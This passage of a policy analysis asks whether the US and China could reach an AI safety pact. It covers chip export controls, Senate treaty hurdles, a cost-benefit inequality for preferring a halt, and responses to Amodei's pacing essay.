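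Chips caused more friction that week than AI safety did. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made safety talks less likely, because Beijing saw infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. The tighter controls would slow China's progress, but they also give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, whose chips would be harder for treaty inspectors to track.

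American politics could change before Chinese policy does. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one Democratic member, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement.

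Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA he expected relations to become more competitive once the new Congress convened in January.

### A deal that neither side wants

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable safety pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Inspections could solve the problem if both governments want to stop and each fears the other will cheat, though they can't help if either would rather race than have both stop.

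Whether a government prefers to race depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Let c be its estimate of the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, D how bad the catastrophe would be, and G how much it expects to gain from a race that goes well. It prefers a halt if:

c × D > (1 − c) × G

An official who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe will prefer a halt if the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as the gain would be good. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than that. An official who puts the chance at one in a thousand would need the catastrophe to be more than 999 times as bad, and one who thinks it impossible will never prefer a halt. The gain is also larger for a government that expects to win, and both governments may expect to. McGuire says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

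The United States and China could also each think a halt favours the other. The United States would give up a lead it hopes will grow, and the training limit would keep China behind.

Scher and colleagues agree that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and in the meantime they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which might include the incident channel. There is some precedent for a rapid change of mind. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. An AI accident might also lead both governments to a treaty, but it would have to be serious enough to frighten them and mild enough to leave time to negotiate.

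A government can also take the danger seriously without wanting a halt. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster is not fixed, as it is in a roll of the dice, because developers and governments can change it by how they build AI. On that view, careful development lowers c and keeps G. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and that by racing to superintelligence the company encourages others to race too. UA.News reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Both companies now want governments to slow the race, but they still plan to reach superintelligence.
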